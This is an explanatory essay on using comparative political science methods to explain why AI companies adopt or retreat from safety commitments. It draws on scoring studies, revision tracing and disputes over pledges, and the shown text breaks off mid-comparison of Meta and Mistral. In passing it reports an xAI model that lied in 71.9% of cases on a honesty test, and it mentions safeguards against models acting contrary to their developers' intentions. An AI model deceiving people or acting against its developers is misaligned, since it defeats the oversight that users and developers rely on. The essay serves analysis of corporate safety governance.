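# How comparative political science can explain why AI companies adopt or abandon safety commitments

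## What AI safety commitments are, and what there is to explain

An AI safety commitment is a company's public statement that it will take or avoid some action to reduce the risks of its AI systems. The relevant companies train large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. Their most important commitments concern severe dangers: help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. These commitments began to accumulate in 2023. By the middle of 2026, several of the best-known developers had loosened or dropped some of them.

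Comparative political science studies why governments, parties and other organisations in similar positions act differently. Political scientists often have only a few cases to study, as with social revolutions, and have developed methods for working with so few. Three of these methods suit AI companies, of which only about a dozen have published detailed safety policies. Structured comparison asks the same questions of each of a few cases. Process tracing tests rival explanations of one case against evidence of how events unfolded. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) uses set logic to find combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. All three methods need a record of what happened and a list of explanations to test.

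### From the White House pledges to the first framework

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed a large gap: the companies had not explained how the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) would affect whether they released the model.

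Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth and last in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

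A week after the second round, Anthropic (2023) published the first document that tied test results to decisions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired capabilities with safeguards. For example, a model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights from non-state thieves and have experts red-team the model intensively before release.

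Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay release of stronger models whenever the required safeguards were not ready. This kind of promise is a pause pledge. The whole document is a safety framework, which is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe dangers and acting on the results.

### How an if-then commitment works

These frameworks set conditional requirements. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

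The primer's worked example concerns weapons advice. The "if" part is a tripwire, a capability that triggers the rest of the commitment. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The ideal test would give the model to novices and count how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, most often, questions about chemistry and biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably some way from the tripwire. A developer can also leave a margin by acting when tests suggest that the capability is close.

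Under the "then" part of this example, the company may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from extracting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. Until the company can meet both requirements, it must not release or even keep such a model. In practice, that probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

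A pause pledge appeals partly because people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can accept the same rule. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects to do little more than run the tests. The pledge can require little of a company at first and a great deal later, when models approach the threshold. In 2023, Anthropic expected that its level-3 requirements could start to constrain it within a year or two. The factors that led a company to adopt a pledge may therefore not reliably predict whether the company will keep it.

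The early frameworks differed in strictness. Anthropic and OpenAI attached particular safeguards to particular capability levels, while Google DeepMind would choose safeguards case by case. In the passage the Carnegie Endowment quotes, Google DeepMind committed to pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", so from the start it could meet its pledge without pausing.

### Seoul, the twelve frameworks and the retreat

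At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also contains a pledge to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds that the company has set.

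Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The twelve were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. (Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same twelve.)

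The other eight signatories appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only Cohere's had neither, so the other eleven companies had made at least one pause pledge that they could abandon.

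The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. In February 2026, Anthropic had replaced its unilateral pledge with one that depends partly on what competitors do. One of the seven reviewers held that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backslid.

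This is expert judgement rather than a count of clauses, and the judges are not neutral. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its concerns. In December 2025, METR had still listed halting conditions for all four companies. Some of the difference is real change, certainly in Anthropic's case, but some may arise because METR recorded whether a clause exists, while the reviewers asked how far it binds.

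The Future of Life Institute also reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive voiced support. Their condition is that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. We therefore need to explain why companies retreated specifically from promises to stop alone.

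### What the law now requires

While companies were revising their safety frameworks, legislators were making them compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds that all nine call for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. One of them, the European code, is formally voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

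| Text | What it requires | Whom it covers | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, safety and security chapter | A framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | The AI Act's duties for such models began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 |
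| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the developer must also follow, incident reports and whistleblower protections | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations with yearly revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |

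California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, according to CSIS.

All twelve frameworks existed before California's SB 53 took effect, so the law cannot have compelled companies to adopt them, though the expectation of a law like it may have encouraged them to. SB 53 also leaves the strength of the framework largely to the developer, who must describe its approach to thresholds and then comply with that description. This could give companies a reason to weaken their wording, since a company that breaks a precise promise now risks breaking the law.

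Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties, which leaves its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and open to revision.

### Two questions and six candidate explanations

This record raises the questions of why companies adopt safety commitments and why they later weaken or abandon them. A company weakens a commitment by rewording it so that it is narrower, vaguer, more conditional or easier to meet. It abandons a commitment by removing it without putting an equivalent in its place. Both differ from non-compliance, which means breaking a commitment whose text still stands. Mistral, for example, promised in Seoul to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and the Future of Life Institute still found none in 2026.

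Six explanations recur in what companies, officials and observers have written:

- Competition: a company will not carry the cost of a safeguard for long if its rivals do not, and an Anthropic executive gave this reason in 2026 for ending commitments that hold "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.
- Expected regulation: a company that foresees a law writes its own rules first, to shape the law or make it seem unnecessary, and the White House did describe the 2023 commitments as a "bridge to government action".
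- Imitation: companies copy a prominent peer, and Williams and Freund count eleven that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, many of them modelled on its policy.
- Beliefs of founders and staff: people who think the dangers are real push their employer to act on them, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that such employees were asking Washington for help with a plan to slow AI down.
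- Learning from experience: a company tries a rule, finds that it works badly and rewrites it, which is how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) accounts for its own revisions.
- Pressure from governments: officials ask for a commitment in public and a company finds it awkward to refuse, as may have happened at the White House and in Seoul.

Several of these can lead companies either to adopt commitments or to abandon them. Companies can copy each other's retreats as easily as their advances, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to retreat too. The prospect of regulation can also fade. CSIS describes a sharp turn towards deregulation in Washington after the change of president in 2025.

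The harder problem is that several explanations fit the same event. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, for substantial advice, which suggests that the beliefs of a small community of safety researchers mattered. It also cited policy proposals emerging in the UK, the EU and the US, which suggests that it expected regulation. The policy appeared two months after Anthropic had made commitments at the White House, which suggests government pressure. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them, which is what a firm worried about competitors would want. A company's stated reasons are incomplete evidence of its motives because it chooses which reasons to state.

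### Cases, conditions and causes

Telling these explanations apart requires a few terms that the three methods share. A case is one instance of what is being studied, so what counts as a case depends on the question. Anthropic is one case in a study of which companies published a framework, but each revision of its framework can be a case in a study of why frameworks change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, which means eight revisions.

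The outcome is what a researcher is trying to explain, such as a company publishing a safety framework or dropping a pause pledge. The research must include cases where the outcome is absent as well as cases where it is present. Studying only the twelve companies that published frameworks could not show what sets them apart from Mistral or Zhipu, which did not. A condition is a feature of a case that may help to cause the outcome, such as having signed the commitments in Seoul or facing a strong rival.

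Saying that a condition caused an outcome implies a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the condition. If the Seoul summit caused Naver to publish its framework, then without the summit Naver would not have published one, or not at that time. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, so they need evidence to stand in for it, such as a similar company that never signed, or an internal Naver planning document that shows whether work had begun before the summit. Anthropic's case is easier because its framework came eight months before the summit, so signing in Seoul cannot have caused the company to adopt one.

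A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows it. Every company with a framework in METR's index has signed the Seoul commitments, so signing looks necessary for publishing a framework across these cases. However, METR built the index around the Seoul signatories, so it could have missed a company that published without signing. Signing is not sufficient, because eight of the twenty signatories have not published a framework for severe risks.

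Signing the Seoul commitments only appears to be necessary for publishing a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the commitments existed (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023), so signing can't have led them to publish. A pattern can therefore hold in every case even though the causal explanation is false for some of them.

Conditions are often sufficient only in combination. Suppose, for illustration, that companies drop pause pledges when a rival is ahead and no law obliges them to keep the pledge, but that neither condition is enough alone. A researcher who tested the conditions one at a time might dismiss both.

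The same outcome can also have different causes in different cases, which political scientists call equifinality. Anthropic adopted a framework on its own initiative, with help from ARC Evals. Naver published one after promising two governments that it would. Adoption may therefore have no single cause, and an average over all twelve companies could describe none of them well.

A causal mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause produces its outcome. In a case of imitation, staff at a second company might read Anthropic's policy, managers might decide they need something comparable, and drafters might borrow its structure. In a case of government pressure, the chain would begin with an official's request and a deadline. Both chains end in a published framework, but they should leave different evidence in drafts, meeting records and dates.

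These traces provide two basic kinds of evidence. Researchers can compare companies to see whether a condition and an outcome occur together, such as whether the companies under the most competitive pressure dropped their pledges while the others kept them. They can also study one company to see whether the steps of the proposed mechanism took place, such as whether the people who rewrote Anthropic's policy discussed competitors before they decided or only when they had to explain the decision. Comparison can reveal a pattern without showing how it arose, and evidence from inside one company may show why it acted but not whether others acted for the same reason.

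## Measuring whether a commitment was adopted, weakened or abandoned

Comparison and process tracing both start from an outcome, but for pause pledges the outcome is disputed. METR found conditions for halting development in Google DeepMind's framework, while a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute held that the company had in effect voided its pledge. Researchers must decide whether Google DeepMind retreated before they can explain why, and it is risky to decide this after looking at the causes. If the definition of retreat is loose enough, a researcher who favours competition as the explanation could count as retreats whichever revisions happened to follow a rival's product launch.

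### From an idea to a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a term. The systematized concept is the one explicit definition the researcher chooses from these. Indicators are the rules for classifying cases under that definition, and scores are the results of applying those rules. A measurement is valid if the scores capture the ideas in the chosen definition.

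The background concept of retreat might include shrinking safety teams, rushed releases and lobbying against regulation, as well as looser promises. Weakening is much narrower and covers only changes of wording. One indicator could be whether "will" has become "may" for the same action. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how frameworks change between versions, documents such a change in Google DeepMind's framework, where a promise that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

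Adcock and Collier insist on separating disputes about how to define a concept from disputes about how to measure it. METR and the reviewer applied different tests to Google DeepMind's pledge, so to resolve their disagreement they would have to agree on what counts as keeping a pledge. Rereading the document more carefully would not resolve it.

Researchers also need separate evidence for the outcome and its cause. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. This clause weakens the commitment by making it more conditional. But a researcher who counts the clause as a weakening should not also cite it to show that competition caused the weakening.

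### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Even to record adoption, which looks like the simplest outcome, researchers must decide how much a document has to contain. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version only in August, so its adoption date depends on that decision. The decision also affects the number of adopters, since all twelve policies in METR's survey specify who is accountable for carrying them out, but only seven cover capability elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

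A company weakens a commitment when it keeps it in a looser form, and abandons it when it leaves nothing equivalent in place. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how its framework might need to improve, and now promises one at least every twelve months, which is a weakening. Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its older policy that "we will delete model weights" for certain security failures, which has no counterpart in version 3.0.

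Whether a commitment was weakened or removed depends on what counts as an equivalent replacement. Anthropic once promised to fully reassess a model when it became notably stronger on a measure of the computing power behind it. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that trigger but introduced risk reports every three to six months. Zhu first classed the change as a removal and later as a weakening. Zhu also treats the end of Anthropic's unilateral pause pledge as a weakening, because the company still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Exactly what it had promised before is disputed. A commitment can also move to another document. For example, Anthropic moved some of its security-audit promises from the Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance framework.

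Non-compliance requires a different kind of evidence altogether, because the researcher has to find out what the company did.

### Why the scores disagree

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The mean company score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

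A zero in this study means the team found no published evidence. A company that secures its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unsecured. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on weight security. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

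Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored only the text of the twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave "will" a higher score than "may consider". In the newest version of the study, the scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and disclose that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

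The Future of Life Institute relied on reviewers' judgement instead of a checklist. In its summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each reviewer graded only some of the domains and decided how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. For the domain on safety frameworks, the institute took its indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI, so agreement between the index and Stelling and colleagues' results is weaker confirmation than it looks.

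Zhu measured how many of the altered commitments companies had loosened. The table compares the four results for six companies.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: practices disclosed by end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: framework text | Future of Life Institute: overall grade points, 2026 (A+ is 4.3) | Zhu: share of traced changes that weaken a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 | 88% (103 of 117) |
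| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 | 94% (30 of 32) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | 2.01 | 59% (23 of 39) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 | 46% (11 of 24) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | 69% (9 of 13) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 | 65% (43 of 66) |

Some of the differences in rank mean little. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator out of 30 in the first column and trails it by one percentage point in the second. A different pair of scorers might produce scores that differ from these by much more than either gap.

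Meta scores a point higher than Google DeepMind on framework text but far lower in the institute's overall grade. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's text has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on discretionary phrases. The institute's overall grade also covers published safety research, testing and the companies' record of harm. But its reviewers graded Google DeepMind higher in the frameworks domain too, with a C to Meta's C-minus, even though they used SaferAI's indicators. They were free to weight the indicators differently, and both companies had revised their texts by then.

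xAI shows how much an overall grade can hide. It has a framework and Zhipu (which the institute lists as Z.ai) has none, and the reviewers accordingly put xAI slightly ahead in that domain. Overall they put it behind Zhipu, partly because of a failing grade for current harms. A researcher studying adoption who used the overall grade as the outcome would have the two companies the wrong way round.

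The last column matters most for explaining retreat. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in the other three columns but also have the highest shares of weakening, possibly because they had promised the most and so had the most to loosen. A high score at one moment doesn't show whether a company is strengthening or weakening its commitments, and treating low scores as a sign of retreat would identify mostly the wrong companies.

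Fewer than half of Meta's traced changes were weakenings, and it added 57 new commitments in the same revision. But one of the eleven weakenings changed its response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counts that change the same as a change in how often Microsoft reviews its framework.

### Following each commitment into the next version

Zhu collected 43 texts, covering the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks. Seven companies had published more than one labelled version, which gave nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these in full for the main analysis. Most of the other seven were revisions for which Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

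For each revision, the coder lists every commitment in the earlier text and looks for its counterpart in the later one. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". It can be retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document, or newly added. A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
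- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- the strength of the obligation
- what the company will disclose
- the consequence of a result

A commitment is strongest when it uses "must" or "will", and gets weaker with "aim to", then "may", then "recommend". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change because such a list defines the scope, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

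Zhu classified 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) as weakenings, removals or relocations. The 230 include 54 changes that loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another, which Zhu counted as weakenings. Counting them all as strengthenings instead would lower the share to about 58%. The 306 also exclude 173 new commitments, and adding those to the total would lower Zhu's share from 75% to 48%. Companies therefore seem to have mostly loosened the existing commitments they chose to rewrite, but the 75% figure does not apply to all the changes they made to their frameworks.

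The weakening share was 78% in revisions made before California's SB 53 took effect and 72% in those made afterwards. This is evidence against the suspicion that the law, by making frameworks enforceable, would push companies towards looser wording. But the evidence is weak because a company that saw the law coming could have loosened its text in advance.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu's main measure concerns what companies tell readers about their revisions. Suppose that someone reads only the company's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. If they would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance, the change is partially announced. If it identifies neither, the change is silent. With $M$ material changes, of which $P$ are partially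 announced and $S$ are silent, there are two versions of the rate:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Microsoft's 2026 revision contains 21 material changes, of which 3 were announced, 5 partially announced and 13 silent. Its strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 86% (18 of 21), and its lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 62% (13 of 21). The longer interval between reviews counts as partially announced because the changelog lists "adjusting the update cadence" without giving the direction. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate is 64% (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate is 30% (118 of 392). All four xAI revisions came with no account, so xAI, the company that explained least, has no rate and is not covered by these overall rates.

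The rate also depends on the size of the unit counted. Splitting one commitment into three raises the rate if the company describes its changes only in general terms. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.

Companies were more often silent about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu uses this difference to choose between two ideas from the sociology of organisations, structural secrecy and decoupling. Diane Vaughan used structural secrecy to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger: specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing how the organisation's small deviations add up. On this view, changelog writers record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest, so omissions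 should be uneven but no more common for weakenings than for strengthenings. Decoupling means that an organisation displays rules its conduct does not match. An organisation concerned with display would describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens, which is the pattern Zhu found.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the percentages make it appear. Under the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings silent against 30% of strengthenings. The gap under the strict reading comes almost entirely from partially announced changes, where the company named the topic but not the direction of the change. The test behind the strict result (p = 0.022) also treats 241 changes as independent, although they come from eight revisions. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight, which is better evidence, but OpenAI's revision has only two strengthenings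 to compare. Decoupling is also a claim about conduct, whereas Zhu compared documents with announcements about documents, so the result shows selective description at most. Zhu infers no intent and notes that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new provisions.

### Language models as coders

One of Anthropic's Claude models coded the data first, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows one by one. Three fresh runs of the same model then recoded all 710 rows. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run disagreed with the existing codes, and had new instances of the model recode them without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 rows.

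Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two other models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on its direction (0.92). On whether it was announced, partially announced or silent, they reached only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about the boundary between announced and partially announced, which the case for decoupling depends on. The re-examination and the review that followed also cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

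No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and held the hypothesis. Agreement among Claude models cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Anthropic makes those models, and more than a third of the traced changes come from its own policies. Zhu has released the fifty-row sample with its instructions, so a few human coders could check the weakest part of the study without much work.

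### What eight revisions can show

Zhu also asked whether itemised changelogs omit less than prose announcements. The strict rate was 61% for the five itemised revisions and 70% for the three described in prose. Zhu used a permutation test to judge whether chance could produce this gap. If the form of the account made no difference, any three of the eight revisions could have been the ones labelled "prose", which gives 56 possible groupings. The gap was at least as large as the real one in seven of them (13%).

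There are 56 possible arrangements, so the smallest one-sided p-value the test can give is 1/56, or about 0.018, which it would give if the three prose revisions were the three most silent. To get below the usual 0.05, the real arrangement has to rank first or second. With so few revisions, the test could easily miss a sizeable effect, so a p-value of 0.13 is not evidence that prose and itemised accounts are equally informative.

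### Disputes over broken commitments

Coding whether a company broke a standing commitment is harder than coding whether its text changed. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes, drawing on monitoring by the Midas Project, a nonprofit critical of the companies.

In August 2025 xAI committed to deploying a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models do. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk, without publishing any account of the change. A dataset with a single column for "retreat" would merge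 the alleged violation with the later weakening of the commitment.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about what its framework requires. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside writers who examined the text, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity.

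In Google's case, the facts are uncertain. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but outsiders cannot check this without Google's records.

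A researcher could code all three as disputed, record both readings and check whether the conclusions hold under each. A count of violations would still penalise companies for making precise commitments, since xAI was easy to catch because it had published a number.

At the other extreme, some texts permit so much that a company can hardly break them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action, and concluded that it demands no evaluation of any risk. They count a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it, a standard that probably no voluntary policy would meet. But they also point out that the framework lets OpenAI's leadership reject the recommendations of its own safety advisers. When a policy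 permits such an override, using it complies with the policy, however unsafe the result.

### Choosing the unit

The same record can be counted as twelve companies, 43 framework texts or 710 commitments, and how common weakening appears depends on which unit researchers count. Weakenings outnumber strengthenings at six of the seven companies with traced revisions and in nine of the twelve revisions, and they make up 75% of the changes to existing commitments. But of the 536 commitments in the twelve earlier texts, companies weakened, removed or relocated 43% and left about as many unchanged.

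Researchers can disagree even about how many texts there are. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file at the same web address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes. A researcher who relied on version numbers would miss these cases.

The effective sample is smaller than 710, because the entries are not all different promises or separate decisions. A commitment that stands through all four xAI revisions enters the data four times. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for 56 of the 230 weakenings, and many of those probably follow from a single decision to stop making certain kinds of unilateral promise.

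A standard formula shows what this does to a sample. If $n$ observations fall into groups of average size $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the members of a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The 306 traced changes fall into twelve revisions, about 25 in each. Nobody has estimated $\rho$ for them, but at a modest value of 0.2 they would carry about as much information as 52 independent changes. Zhu's 95% interval for the weakening share would then widen from 70–80% to roughly 63–87%. If $\rho$ were 1, the 306 changes would carry only as much information as twelve independent ones.

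A sensible unit of analysis is the thing the suspected cause acts on. For retreat, that is the revision, because a rival's progress or a new law affects a company's decision to rewrite its document. Counts of the commitments weakened or abandoned then describe how far each revision went. This leaves at most nineteen revisions from seven companies, and they are not independent because the companies watch and copy one another.

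## Comparing companies: which cases to pair and what a pairing shows

The oldest rules for comparing a few cases come from *A System of Logic* (1843) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill proposed comparing instances of a phenomenon to rule out circumstances that cannot have caused it. Political scientists mostly use two of his methods.

In the method of agreement, a researcher takes cases that share an outcome and looks for conditions present in all of them. If there is only one, it is the candidate cause. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with one that doesn't. If they differ in only one condition, that condition is the candidate cause.

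The method of agreement can go wrong when different causes produce the same outcome, which political scientists call equifinality. Anthropic and Naver both published safety frameworks, but Anthropic is American and Naver is South Korean, and only Naver had signed the Seoul summit commitments before it published. A researcher using the method would therefore rule out both nationality and the summit as causes, even though the summit may have caused Naver to publish.

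Mill himself doubted that these methods would work on societies. He argued that to learn whether protective tariffs make a nation rich, we would need two nations alike in everything except their tariffs, and that no such pair exists.

### Most-similar and most-different designs

Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune turned similar reasoning into two ways of choosing cases in *The Logic of Comparative Social Inquiry* (1970). In a most-similar design, the researcher picks cases that share as many background conditions as possible but differ in the outcome, and looks for the cause among the remaining differences. In a most-different design, the cases have little in common. Przeworski and Teune used this design to test whether a relationship among people, such as the one between education and voting, holds inside each country. If it does, the differences between the countries probably don't affect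 it. They preferred the most-different design because even similar countries differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, describe the version of the most-different design that most researchers now use, in which the cases share only the suspected cause and the outcome. They report that analysts usually consider it weaker than the most-similar design.

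To get a cause out of either design, a researcher has to assume three things:

- No omitted cause: the list of conditions includes everything that matters.
- No interaction: the effect of each condition does not depend on the others.
- No chance: the same conditions always produce the same outcome.

Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, shows how demanding this is for a pair of cases. Let $Y_{1,T}$ be the outcome in company 1, which has the suspected cause, and $Y_{1,C}$ the outcome it would have had without it. The effect of the cause on company 1 is $Y_{1,T}-Y_{1,C}$. Nobody can observe $Y_{1,C}$, so the researcher substitutes the outcome in company 2, which lacks the cause. The difference between the companies then has two parts:

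$$Y_{1,T}-Y_{2,C}=(Y_{1,T}-Y_{1,C})+(Y_{1,C}-Y_{2,C})$$

The first bracket is the effect we want to estimate. The second is the gap that would separate the two companies even if neither had the cause, and the comparison gives the right answer only if that gap is zero. In a large experiment, random assignment makes such gaps roughly cancel out across the groups, but with one company on each side there are no other gaps to offset this one.

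Seawright tests the argument that the remaining differences are too small to matter by comparing two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard. Koch defended his political views in public far more than Menard did, perhaps because Menard's fortune came from a chain of shops that customers could boycott. But the two also differed in family background, social circle and philanthropy. Anyone who thinks that social circles matter as much as boycotts has no reason to accept the comparison, so it persuades only people who already believed that the risk of a boycott was the main cause.

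### Meta and Mistral

Meta and Mistral look like a promising most-similar pair. Both signed the Seoul commitments and have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By mid-2026 Meta had published a full framework and Mistral had not.

| | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | Yes | Yes |
| Has released open-weight models | Yes | Yes |
| Signed the 2023 White House commitments | Yes | No |
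| Home country | United States | France |
| Main source of income | Advertising | AI models and services |
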